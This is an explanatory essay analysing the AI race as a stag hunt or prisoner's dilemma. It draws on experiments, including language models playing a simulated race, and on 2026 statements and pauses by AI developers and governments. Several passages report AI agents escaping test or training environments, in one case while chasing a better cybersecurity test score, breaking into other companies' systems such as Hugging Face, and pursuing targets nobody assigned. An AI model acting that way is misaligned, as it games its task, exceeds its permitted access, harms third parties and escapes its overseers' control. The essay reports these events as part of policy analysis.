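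People's attitudes to risk did not help predict their behaviour. Before the race, each participant had chosen one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a large but uncertain one. Those who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to act unsafely in the race.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* how seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played this race compared with the human participants. Each model played against a copy of itself. The researchers analysed 60 sequences of choices per model and 340 from people.

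Over the first five rounds, people acted unsafely 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also responded differently to the maximum risk. The next table shows the five models for which the paper gives separate figures, along with the human figures from above.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | At 60% | At 90% |
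|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10%, the lowest level tested, and almost never at the highest level. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was also mostly safe at 60%. It therefore raced where unsafe play is dominant in the two-strategy calculation, and was cautious in both treatments inside the coexistence band. GPT-5-nano was mostly safe even at 10%, where playing safe meant giving up a large advantage for little protection.

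GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to the human one, but its behaviour differed from people's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of choices and found eleven common patterns. People followed all of them, but about half of GPT-5.4-nano's sequences fitted none. GPT-5-nano stayed almost entirely within three mostly safe patterns, and the two Claude models within two that began with both players safe. The opponent's previous move was by far the most useful predictor in a statistical model of human choices. The same was true of Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5-nano's choices were more closely related to its position in the race, and those of two Gemini models to the maximum risk.

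Telling a model to represent a highly risk-tolerant executive instead of a highly cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of group size.

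It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The seven models may have done better. Playing against a copy also makes it easier to match the other side's choice than it would be for developers with different systems and instructions.

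### Comparison with the selection theories

Harsanyi and Selten's rule of choosing the equilibrium with the highest payoff for everyone is a poor general predictor of behavior. It predicts an effort of 7 in the minimum-effort game for any group size, but the large groups ended up near 1. It predicts better for fixed pairs and for stag-hunt players who can exchange messages.

Risk dominance predicts choices better in the stag hunts than in the simulated AI race. In the last round of the 16-game experiment, most players made the risk-dominant choice in 14 games. They split evenly in one, and in the other, where the critical belief was 47%, only 40% chose the risk-dominant stag. But when people played a single game, many chose stag even though hare was risk-dominant. In the simulated AI race, safe play becomes risk-dominant at a maximum risk of 66%, yet people behaved almost identically when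 the maximum was 60% and when it was 90%. An evolutionary model restricted to four strategies was no more accurate at its main setting, where it predicted 98% unsafe choices at the 60% maximum and 2% at 90%. Domingos and Han could match the data more closely only by making the model's players respond weakly to payoffs and often change strategy at random.

These experiments do not directly test global games, because no participant received a private estimate of the payoffs. In the climate experiments, everyone had the same information about the uncertain threshold. Cooperation failed there because the uncertainty removed the cautious equilibrium, not because private doubts made that equilibrium too risky to rely on.

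The evidence fits learning from recent play better. In a large weakest-link group, as Crawford explains, the best equilibrium is unstable because one person's lapse makes high effort a mistake for everyone else. When people meet in random pairs, high effort can survive some lapses, since most partners are still choosing it. Learning also explains how sessions of the same stag hunt could end so differently. But 10 or 15 rounds are too few to test the evolutionary models' long-run predictions.

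Experiments give less support to the idea that people choose recklessness because they dislike risk. Dal Bó and colleagues repeated their experiment with payments in lottery tickets, a method meant to make people indifferent to risk, and behaviour hardly changed. In the AI race experiment, participants' gamble choices did not predict unsafe play either. A developer's fear of being the only cautious one may therefore depend more on what it expects its rival to do than on its general attitude to risk.

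Baliga and Sjöström's account, in which fear of a few committed racers spreads to everyone else, was not tested here because all the participants faced the same payoffs. Testing it would require giving a few players a private reason to be reckless and seeing whether the others became reckless too.

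## What AI developers and governments have said and done

Participants in the experiments saw their payoffs on a screen. The payoffs of real AI companies and governments can't be observed directly, so the evidence has to come from what these actors promise and what they then do.

A developer's promises alone reveal little about whether it faces a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example, with the prize at 100, a damage-to-prize ratio of 4 gives a stag hunt and a ratio of 2 gives a prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a developer gains if its rival slows down. It also gains from a rule that forces both to be cautious instead of reckless, which raises its payoff from −18 to 42 in the stag hunt and from 16 to 46 in the prisoner's dilemma. But if the rival has slowed down and no rule requires the developer to do the same, racing on lowers its payoff by 10 in the stag hunt and raises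 it by 10 in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Conduct | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to slow down if others do | Yes | Yes |
| Supports rules that bind everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Slows down after its rivals have, with no rule in force | Yes | No |
| Slows down first | Only if sure enough that rivals will follow | No |

A developer that matches a rival's restraint could be in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Developers meet the same rivals repeatedly, and fear of retaliation can lead a player in a prisoner's dilemma to match restraint too.

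### Promises with conditions

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at the same meeting that he would like more time, but that rival states were building the same technology at a similar pace and an enforceable agreement with them would be hard to reach. He added that if China could not get advanced chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work it out. Taken at their word, they described a stag hunt between their companies, though Amodei thought cooperation between states would be harder to achieve.

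In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories fear that progress will speed up sharply if AI takes over AI research, and write that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing progress.

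The AI workers described in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma", since AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but anyone who slows down alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. The situation would be a prisoner's dilemma only if a company preferred to keep racing after all the others had slowed down, and nothing in the statement implies this. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the statement because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination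 may be needed. This reason makes sense in a stag hunt, where a public declaration can change what rivals expect of each other even if it contains no new information.

In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.) Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, summarises Pachocki's position as saying that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but that its acting alone is not enough, so companies and countries must agree on safety standards and enforce them. The plan to hold back is unusual because it does not depend on what rivals do.

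Pachocki also said that the best argument he knew for training smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other AI. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument gives a developer much less reason to race when its rivals have all slowed down than when they are reckless.

OpenAI's conduct that week is consistent with either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt in which it expected its rivals to race. It had released GPT-6 Astra three days before Pachocki's essay appeared. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported on the day of Pachocki's essay that its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday.

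### One commitment and the replies

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
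- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. The second depends on its competitors and the third on governments. He explained that "pacing" meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm that they are, not halting training. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate.

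Evaluators could help rivals find out sooner if a company broke an agreement, though they do not slow the company down by themselves. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that earlier detection can determine whether restraint lasts.

Amodei gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in the Hugging Face attack a group of agents had pursued targets that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

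The damage-to-prize ratio depends on which catastrophe a developer has in mind, because D counts only what each rival itself would lose. Damage of that size would fall mostly on other people, so a company hoping for a prize worth trillions could still have a low ratio and be in a prisoner's dilemma. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, including the company's leaders and staff, the ratio is much higher.

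Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give independent evaluators the same kind of access, which was the only thing Anthropic had committed itself to. He also said that shifting the focus to safety would involve a sacrifice but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

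Parekh (2026) writes in a newsletter on the "speed limit" proposal that Elon Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Nvidia sells chips to the competitors, so it benefits from a fast race whoever wins. The quick agreement shows that the heads of rival companies were willing to endorse restraint in public. Agreeing on details was harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* describes Altman taking employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will find out how difficult it is to get all the leading developers to adopt one together.

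### What the companies slowed down

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported delays.

| Company | What it slowed down | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model training, in the summer | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, in September | An agent had escaped from its training environment |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January | More time for security and alignment |
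| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days after training | To begin limiting the speed of self-improvement |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Its tools for detecting misuse needed improvement |

OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about the game between rivals. A company whose own controls have just failed has reason to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's delay is more informative because no incident caused it, as Amodei explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026).

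Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay could use up almost half of it. Anthropic may lose less ground than that, since it can improve its existing models in the meantime. It has also moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams into alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

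Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the wait Amodei would like the law to require of the whole industry. He recommends 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap is consistent with both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because in each game caution puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals are not cautious. But a company in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would have no reason to accept even a short delay unless the delay barely hurt the company or brought some other benefit, such as a better reputation.

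OpenAI also published an essay on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind, and that they describe the September pause as having "a real competitive cost". They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026) calls the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

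*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Constantin and Lotz, 2026) does not mention a new delay by OpenAI in response to Anthropic's. The day before the two essays appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A few days is too short to conclude that rivals will not follow Anthropic's example. By the time Anthropic's delay ends, their behaviour should be better evidence about the game than their statements have been.

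### Safety policies and careless rivals

The safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in force in 2025 all covered what the company might do if a rival took fewer precautions.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the total risk would then be small, and promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and still be more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's Frontier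 Safety Framework noted that some precautions achieve much less unless everyone takes them, and that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's reason is that the second reckless rival adds less risk than the first, which is also the assumption behind the coexistence band. These clauses are therefore fairly direct evidence that the companies regard precautions as strategic complements, at least for some dangers. They don't show whether a company would exploit a rival that remained cautious.

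In his November essay, Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. If he is right, a careful developer can contain some of the harm from a reckless one, which could make precautions strategic substitutes and the race a game of chicken rather than a stag hunt. A developer could then believe it should stay cautious and close to the front even if its rivals were reckless.

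OpenAI's policy also contained a promise that did not depend on competitors. Nolan reports that the company had pledged to pause development at the "critical" level of risk until it could build better controls, and that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have reached that level. OpenAI did not confirm this, but said it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved and restricted access to it.

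### Governments and beliefs about the danger

In the spring and summer, the US government began to control the release of advanced models while resisting general rules. After Anthropic revealed in April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit long-hidden security flaws, the Trump administration took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper. Export controls later forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its models. Because the government imposed these delays, they are some evidence of how it viewed the danger, but not of whether the companies would have slowed down voluntarily.

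In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a slowdown. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, in remarks quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". The first remark is about what China will do, and a state in a stag hunt would also race if it were certain that its rival would. The second, taken literally, implies that losing the race is as bad as any catastrophe. The damage-to-prize ratio would then be close to zero, and the United States would race even if China stopped, at least when caution means building carefully. Determining which of these explains the administration's position would require knowing what it would do if it could confirm that China had paused.

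President Trump dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax" days after Amodei's first essay. But later in September, during a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with recommending industry-wide measures similar to his embedded evaluators. The administration therefore played down the worst danger while preparing for some shared ones. A hotline would not require either country to slow down, so they could still race.

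The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (Huxiu, 2026; roughly, "We must not be frightened by Silicon Valley's talk of braking AI") argues that a country that slows down while behind will never catch up. It also argues that international coordination, outside audits and compulsory standards would turn the leaders' market position into law. In its view, which is not a government position, China should keep its own pace and treat safety as a capability to develop rather than as a brake.

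The laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model reasons the same way. Amodei's proposals give a Chinese reader some grounds for suspicion. He wants coordination with China but also tighter export controls, and he presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead. For China, mutual caution on those terms would mean a high chance of coming second.

AI developers and researchers disagree about how large the danger is, but some give high estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The survey cited by Roussel and colleagues found similar worries among many AI researchers. But in the two-player calculation, the type of game depends on how much caution would reduce the risk, not on how high the risk is overall. Amodei claims that caution would reduce it a great deal. He rejects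 the idea of a fixed chance of disaster and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

Polls of the general public are harder to connect to the race. The Huxiu commentary cites a Gallup survey in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres locally. People may object to a data centre because of noise or electricity prices, so the survey doesn't measure how many fear a catastrophe. The opposition could still slow American developers, and the commentary presents it as an opportunity for China to catch up.

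### Cheap talk, incumbents and China

The technology critic Dave Karpf points out that Amodei's great worry about the race was not enough to make him delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also disputes Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because supervisors are backed by government penalties. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cites OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits.

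This charge is more serious than a broken promise would be, because rivals in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma should welcome an effective rule that binds everyone. A company that opposes such a rule may object to its details or to having different rules in each state, but it may also prefer the race to mutual caution. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards that no government has yet required, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

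Anthropic's later delays partly address Karpf's objection, although the company still went public. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delays, which suggests that investors did not expect a heavy loss, but one morning's price is weak evidence. Mowshowitz remains sceptical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

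Mowshowitz also doubts Amodei's "Race to the Top", the idea that a successful and careful company leads others to copy its practices. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the same practices. If this works, caution helps a company recruit and so puts it at less of a disadvantage in the race. Mowshowitz objects that a company leading by example also has to stay near the front, which pushes its competitors to go faster, and he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low.

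Karpf also complains in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company calling for restraint is the one that is winning. A slowdown could preserve its lead, and an antitrust waiver would let the largest companies make agreements that the law normally forbids. But self-interest does not prove insincerity, and in Roussel and colleagues' model the leader is also more willing to pause. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would burden Anthropic and spare small competitors.

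The charge of naivety about China is strongest against a complete stop, which Amodei also rejects. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His case for a limited slowdown depends on the American lead, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and adds that the United States has other ways to restrain China. But two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead if China did not pause and each wait set American developers back by its full length. The actual loss should be smaller, because Amodei's waiting period only stops companies from using a new model to improve its successors and lets them continue other work.

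## What could move rivals to the cautious equilibrium

A legal speed limit on AI development would change what rivals gain by being reckless, and a large enough change would make caution the only stable outcome. Outside evaluators can instead give each rival better reason to expect caution from the other, without changing the payoffs. In a one-time race, changing expectations is enough only inside the coexistence band, where caution and recklessness are both equilibria.

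### Making recklessness pay less

In the basic example, a reckless rival beats a cautious one 80% of the time, the risks of catastrophe are 2%, 12% and 17%, and the band runs from 3 to 6. Suppose faster testing methods, or a compulsory wait before building on a new model, cut the reckless rival's chance of winning to 70%. Recklessness is then worth 0.2 of the prize instead of 0.3. Dividing 0.2 by the increases in risk, 0.10 and 0.05, gives a band from 2 to 4, so a race at a ratio of 5 loses its reckless equilibrium.

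The next table compares this with other changes, measuring every ratio against the original prize.

| Change | Band | Stable at a ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 6 | Caution or recklessness |
| Reckless rival wins 70% instead of 80% | 2 to 4 | Caution |
| Expected penalty for recklessness of 10% of the prize | 2 to 4 | Caution |
| Winner gives the loser 10% of the prize | 2.4 to 4.8 | Caution |
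| Recklessness adds half as much risk | 6 to 12 | Recklessness |

The last row shows that making recklessness less dangerous can raise the overall risk. Two rivals at a ratio of 5 who trusted each other previously ran a 2% risk. When recklessness adds only 5 and 2.5 percentage points, both are reckless and the risk rises to 9.5%. Stafford and colleagues found a similar reversal in their model. Safety research is a more dependable way to encourage caution when it makes precautions quicker than when it makes skipping them less dangerous.

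A penalty deters only if rivals expect to pay it. If regulators catch half of all reckless developers, the fine must be 20% of the prize to have the effect shown in the table. A developer that wins a decisive advantage may also be able to ignore the regulator.

At a ratio of 5, a national rule can move both rivals to caution even if it binds only one. A penalty of just over 5% of the prize makes caution that rival's best choice whatever the other does. The other's best reply to caution is caution, so it should follow, provided it can see the rule working. The common objection that a national rule restrains one side and lets the other win is correct at a ratio of 2, where a rival does best by exploiting a cautious opponent.

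A government could also insure developers against being the only cautious one. At a ratio of 3.5, with the prize at 100, a developer facing a reckless rival gets −22 by being cautious and −9.5 by being reckless. Guaranteeing slightly more than 12.5 to a developer that is cautious while its rival is reckless makes caution the better reply to either choice by the rival. Both developers are then cautious, and nobody claims the money. At a ratio of 2, a large enough guarantee turns the prisoner's dilemma into chicken, so one side races and the guarantor has to pay. The guarantee is also useless if a developer believes money cannot compensate for losing, as a state that fears conquest might.

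These levers are weaker if the risk depends only on the least careful rival. Recklessness then stays stable as long as it gives any advantage, but reducing that advantage still helps by lowering the critical belief. With a 10% risk once anyone is reckless and a ratio of 5, cutting the reckless side's chance of winning from 80% to 70% lowers the critical belief from 60% to 40%.

### Sharing the prize

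Developers could share the prize through a windfall clause, under which any developer that makes extremely large profits from AI gives part of them to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this clause to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Both sides benefit from the donated share whoever wins, so only the remainder is worth racing for. If developers pledge half, the gap between winning and losing halves. The clause therefore lowers V, but it also changes D, because the value of losing safely rises or falls depending on how much the loser values the donations.

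Their formula gives a large effect in the earlier two-team example, where teams considered defeat as bad as disaster. Suppose each team values a fully donated prize 60% as much as winning and keeping the prize. Pledging half the prize then cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 20%, and pledging 62.5% cuts it to zero. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.25 without the clause to 0.56 with the larger pledge. Bova and colleagues find that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, because they have more to gain from safety.

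A leader so far ahead that it would be completely safe without the clause can only lose by signing it. The clause also doesn't improve safety if firms consider the donations as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is true of profits but much less true of military dominance. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that even when the prize is profits, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money.

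### Aumann's objection to promises

Rivals inside the band could try to build trust by promising caution, the cooperative choice. Aumann's objection to such promises, in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), is that even a player who plans not to cooperate wants the other to cooperate. In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if both play safe. If they choose differently, the one who plays safe gets 8 and the other gets 0. A player who intends to play safe still gains 1 if the other cooperates, so players will promise to cooperate whether or not they mean it. Charness quotes Aumann in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000) as concluding that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

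The objection applies to the race at every damage-to-prize ratio. When its rival switches to caution, a reckless developer gains

(w − 1/2)V + (p2 − p1)D.

The first term, the better chance of winning, is always positive, and the second, the reduction in risk, is never negative in these examples. A developer that plans to be reckless therefore always wants its rival to believe it will be cautious.

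Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, distinguish two properties of a promise. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects others to believe it then wants to keep it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. A promise of caution is self-committing inside the coexistence band but not in a prisoner's dilemma, and it is not self-signalling in either.

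Farrell and Rabin accept the force of Aumann's argument but suspect that talk would still help stag hunters cooperate a good deal. Farrell had earlier suggested that it matters whether players speak before or after choosing. A player who has already chosen recklessness has every reason to lie, but one who speaks before choosing may expect the listener to cooperate, and then does best by keeping the promise to cooperate.

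Charness tested this with one-way written messages. When senders wrote before choosing, pairs in three stag hunts reached the better outcome 86% of the time, compared with 13% to 21% without messages. When senders had to choose before writing, results were closer to Aumann's prediction. In a prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate, but only 12% of those who promised did so. This suggests that developers should seek assurances before they settle budgets and training schedules, because a promise from a company that has already planned a sprint deserves less trust.

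Aumann's objection is harder to answer when one side may be a committed racer. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, consider two firms that each gain 10 if both invest, while a firm that invests alone loses 90. There is a one-in-five chance that the first firm has high costs and will never invest. The second firm therefore expects to lose at least 10 by investing (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90), so it stays out.

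Whether talk helps depends on a small side effect of each firm's investment on the other. If one firm's investment lowers the other's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm has no reason to encourage investment, so it reports its costs honestly and two low-cost firms can invest. If the investment instead raises the other's payoff by 1, a high-cost firm will claim to have low costs, and neither firm invests. A race resembles the second case, because even a committed racer benefits from a rival's caution. Baliga and Sjöström reached their more hopeful result by assuming that both sides have private preferences and both send messages.

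### Agreements that bind nobody until all sign

An assurance contract removes the danger of moving first, because each rival signs a commitment to be cautious that takes effect only if all the others sign. Bova and colleagues use this design for their windfall clause, and many of the AI companies' promises already include a looser version of this condition.

Suppose two rivals expect to race if the contract fails. With the prize at 100, their payoffs are:

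| Outcome | Ratio of 3.5 (stag hunt) | Ratio of 2 (prisoner's dilemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone refuses and both race | −9.5 | 16 |
| Both sign and comply | 43 | 46 |
| Both sign, and one breaks the contract alone | 38 | 56 |
| Both sign, and one complies alone | −22 | −4 |

Signing the contract is attractive in both games because a rival that signs loses nothing if the other refuses, and gains 52.5 or 30, depending on the game, if both sign and comply. In the stag hunt, a rival that expects the other to comply would lose 5 by breaking the contract, so no penalty is needed. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would gain 10 by breaking the contract, so deterring it requires an expected penalty of at least 10.

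The contract protects a signatory from rivals who refuse to sign, but not from those who sign and cheat, so self-policing still depends on trust. At a ratio of 3.5, each signatory must be at least 71% sure that the other will comply, and a signature does not prove this. A developer that plans to cheat would gain 47.5 by bringing the contract into force and deceiving a rival that complies, so Aumann's objection applies to signatures as well as promises.

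Requiring unanimity also gives every rival a veto. If ten developers are each 90% likely to sign and decide independently, the chance that all ten sign is 35%. A refusal might come from a developer that does not believe in the danger, or from a leader that expects to win anyway.

### The smallest group that tips the rest

When there are more than two rivals, they may not all need to agree. Heal and Kunreuther (2010), in *Social Reinforcement*, define a tipping set as a group whose switch makes the better outcome the only equilibrium for everyone else. In one of their examples, each of ten players gets 4 for staying with the old choice, or 1 for each other player who has switched if they switch to the new one. Five players must switch before the rest want to follow. If the old choice pays only 0.5, one player is enough.

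In a hypothetical race between five developers, recklessness is always worth 15% of the prize to a developer. The first to be reckless adds 10 percentage points of risk, the second 8, and the others 6, 4 and 2. A higher damage-to-prize ratio makes caution worthwhile even when more of the others are reckless, so fewer developers have to commit to caution.

| Damage-to-prize ratio | Developers who must commit to caution to tip the rest |
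|---|---|
| 1.5 to 1.9 | 4 |
| 1.9 to 2.5 | 3 |
| 2.5 to 3.75 | 2 |
| 3.75 to 7.5 | 1 |

At a ratio of 3, for example, caution is worthwhile for a developer as long as no more than two others are reckless. If two developers commit to caution, each of the remaining three faces at most two reckless rivals and so prefers caution too. If the risk depends only on the least careful developer, four of the five must commit at any ratio within the band, because a single reckless rival makes everyone else's care pointless.

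Which players switch first can matter as much as how many do. In another of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, the old choice gives player 1 a payoff of 0.91, player 2 twice that, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. If player 10 switches, player 1 gains by following, then player 2, and eventually everyone. But once all ten have switched, player 10 gets only 9, so it would rather switch back, and the others would then follow it in reverse order. Universal adoption is therefore not an equilibrium in this example unless someone pays player 10 at least 0.1 to stay. In Polborn's model, too, the most useful rival to bind first is the one most tempted by the prize.

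Paying a small group of rivals to be cautious may be worthwhile if it leads the rest to follow. In Kunreuther and Heal's security model, the smallest group able to tip the others into taking precautions is also the cheapest to persuade. They also find that tipping is impossible when precautions are strategic substitutes, as with vaccination.

### Treaties with a participation threshold

A treaty can combine an assurance contract with a tipping group by taking effect once enough states, but not necessarily all, have joined. A well-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It required ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals in 1986. The consumption requirement meant that small users could not bring the treaty into force without the large ones.

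The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with states that stayed outside. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions made staying out more costly as more states joined. Otherwise, a state could have left the cuts to others and taken over the business they gave up.

An example with 100 identical countries shows how the threshold works. Phasing out the chemicals costs each country 2 more than it gains from its own cuts. For every pair with one country in the treaty and one outside it, each of the two loses trade worth 0.1.

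| Other members | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 9.0 | 2.9 |
| 59 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 60 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 2.0 | 9.9 |

Each of the 100 countries gains from joining the treaty only if at least 60 others join, so the treaty should take effect at 61 members. If it took effect at 30, its members would do better by leaving. If it required all 100, any one country could block it. With the threshold at 61, early signatories risk nothing, and once the treaty takes effect, the remaining countries want to join. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol.

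Cooperation was easier on ozone than it would be in a technology race for several reasons. The United States, the largest consumer, expected to benefit from cutting its own use even if others did not, so caution was close to a dominant strategy for it. Producers were developing substitutes, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. No country could win a decisive advantage by making refrigerants for a few more years. An AI treaty could count computing power as the Montreal Protocol counted chemicals, and could deny advanced chips to states that stayed out. That sanction would fail against a state that made its own chips or expected to win before the shortage slowed it down.

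*Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) proposes looking for a tipping set of countries as an alternative to negotiating one global agreement. For AI, the number of states that matter may be so small that the tipping set includes nearly all of them. If the United States and China are the only serious competitors, persuading just one to be cautious achieves little unless its caution is enough to lead the other to follow.

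### What verification has to show

Verification answers Aumann's objection by giving a rival evidence that a dishonest developer would find hard to fake. Even imperfect verification can be enough. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to be cautious or reckless, and inspectors never wrongly accuse a cautious developer. If inspectors catch 60% of reckless developers, a clean report raises the estimated chance that the rival is cautious from 50% to 71%, which is just enough to justify caution at a ratio of 3.5. At a ratio of 3.1, near the bottom of the band, inspectors would have to catch 93%.

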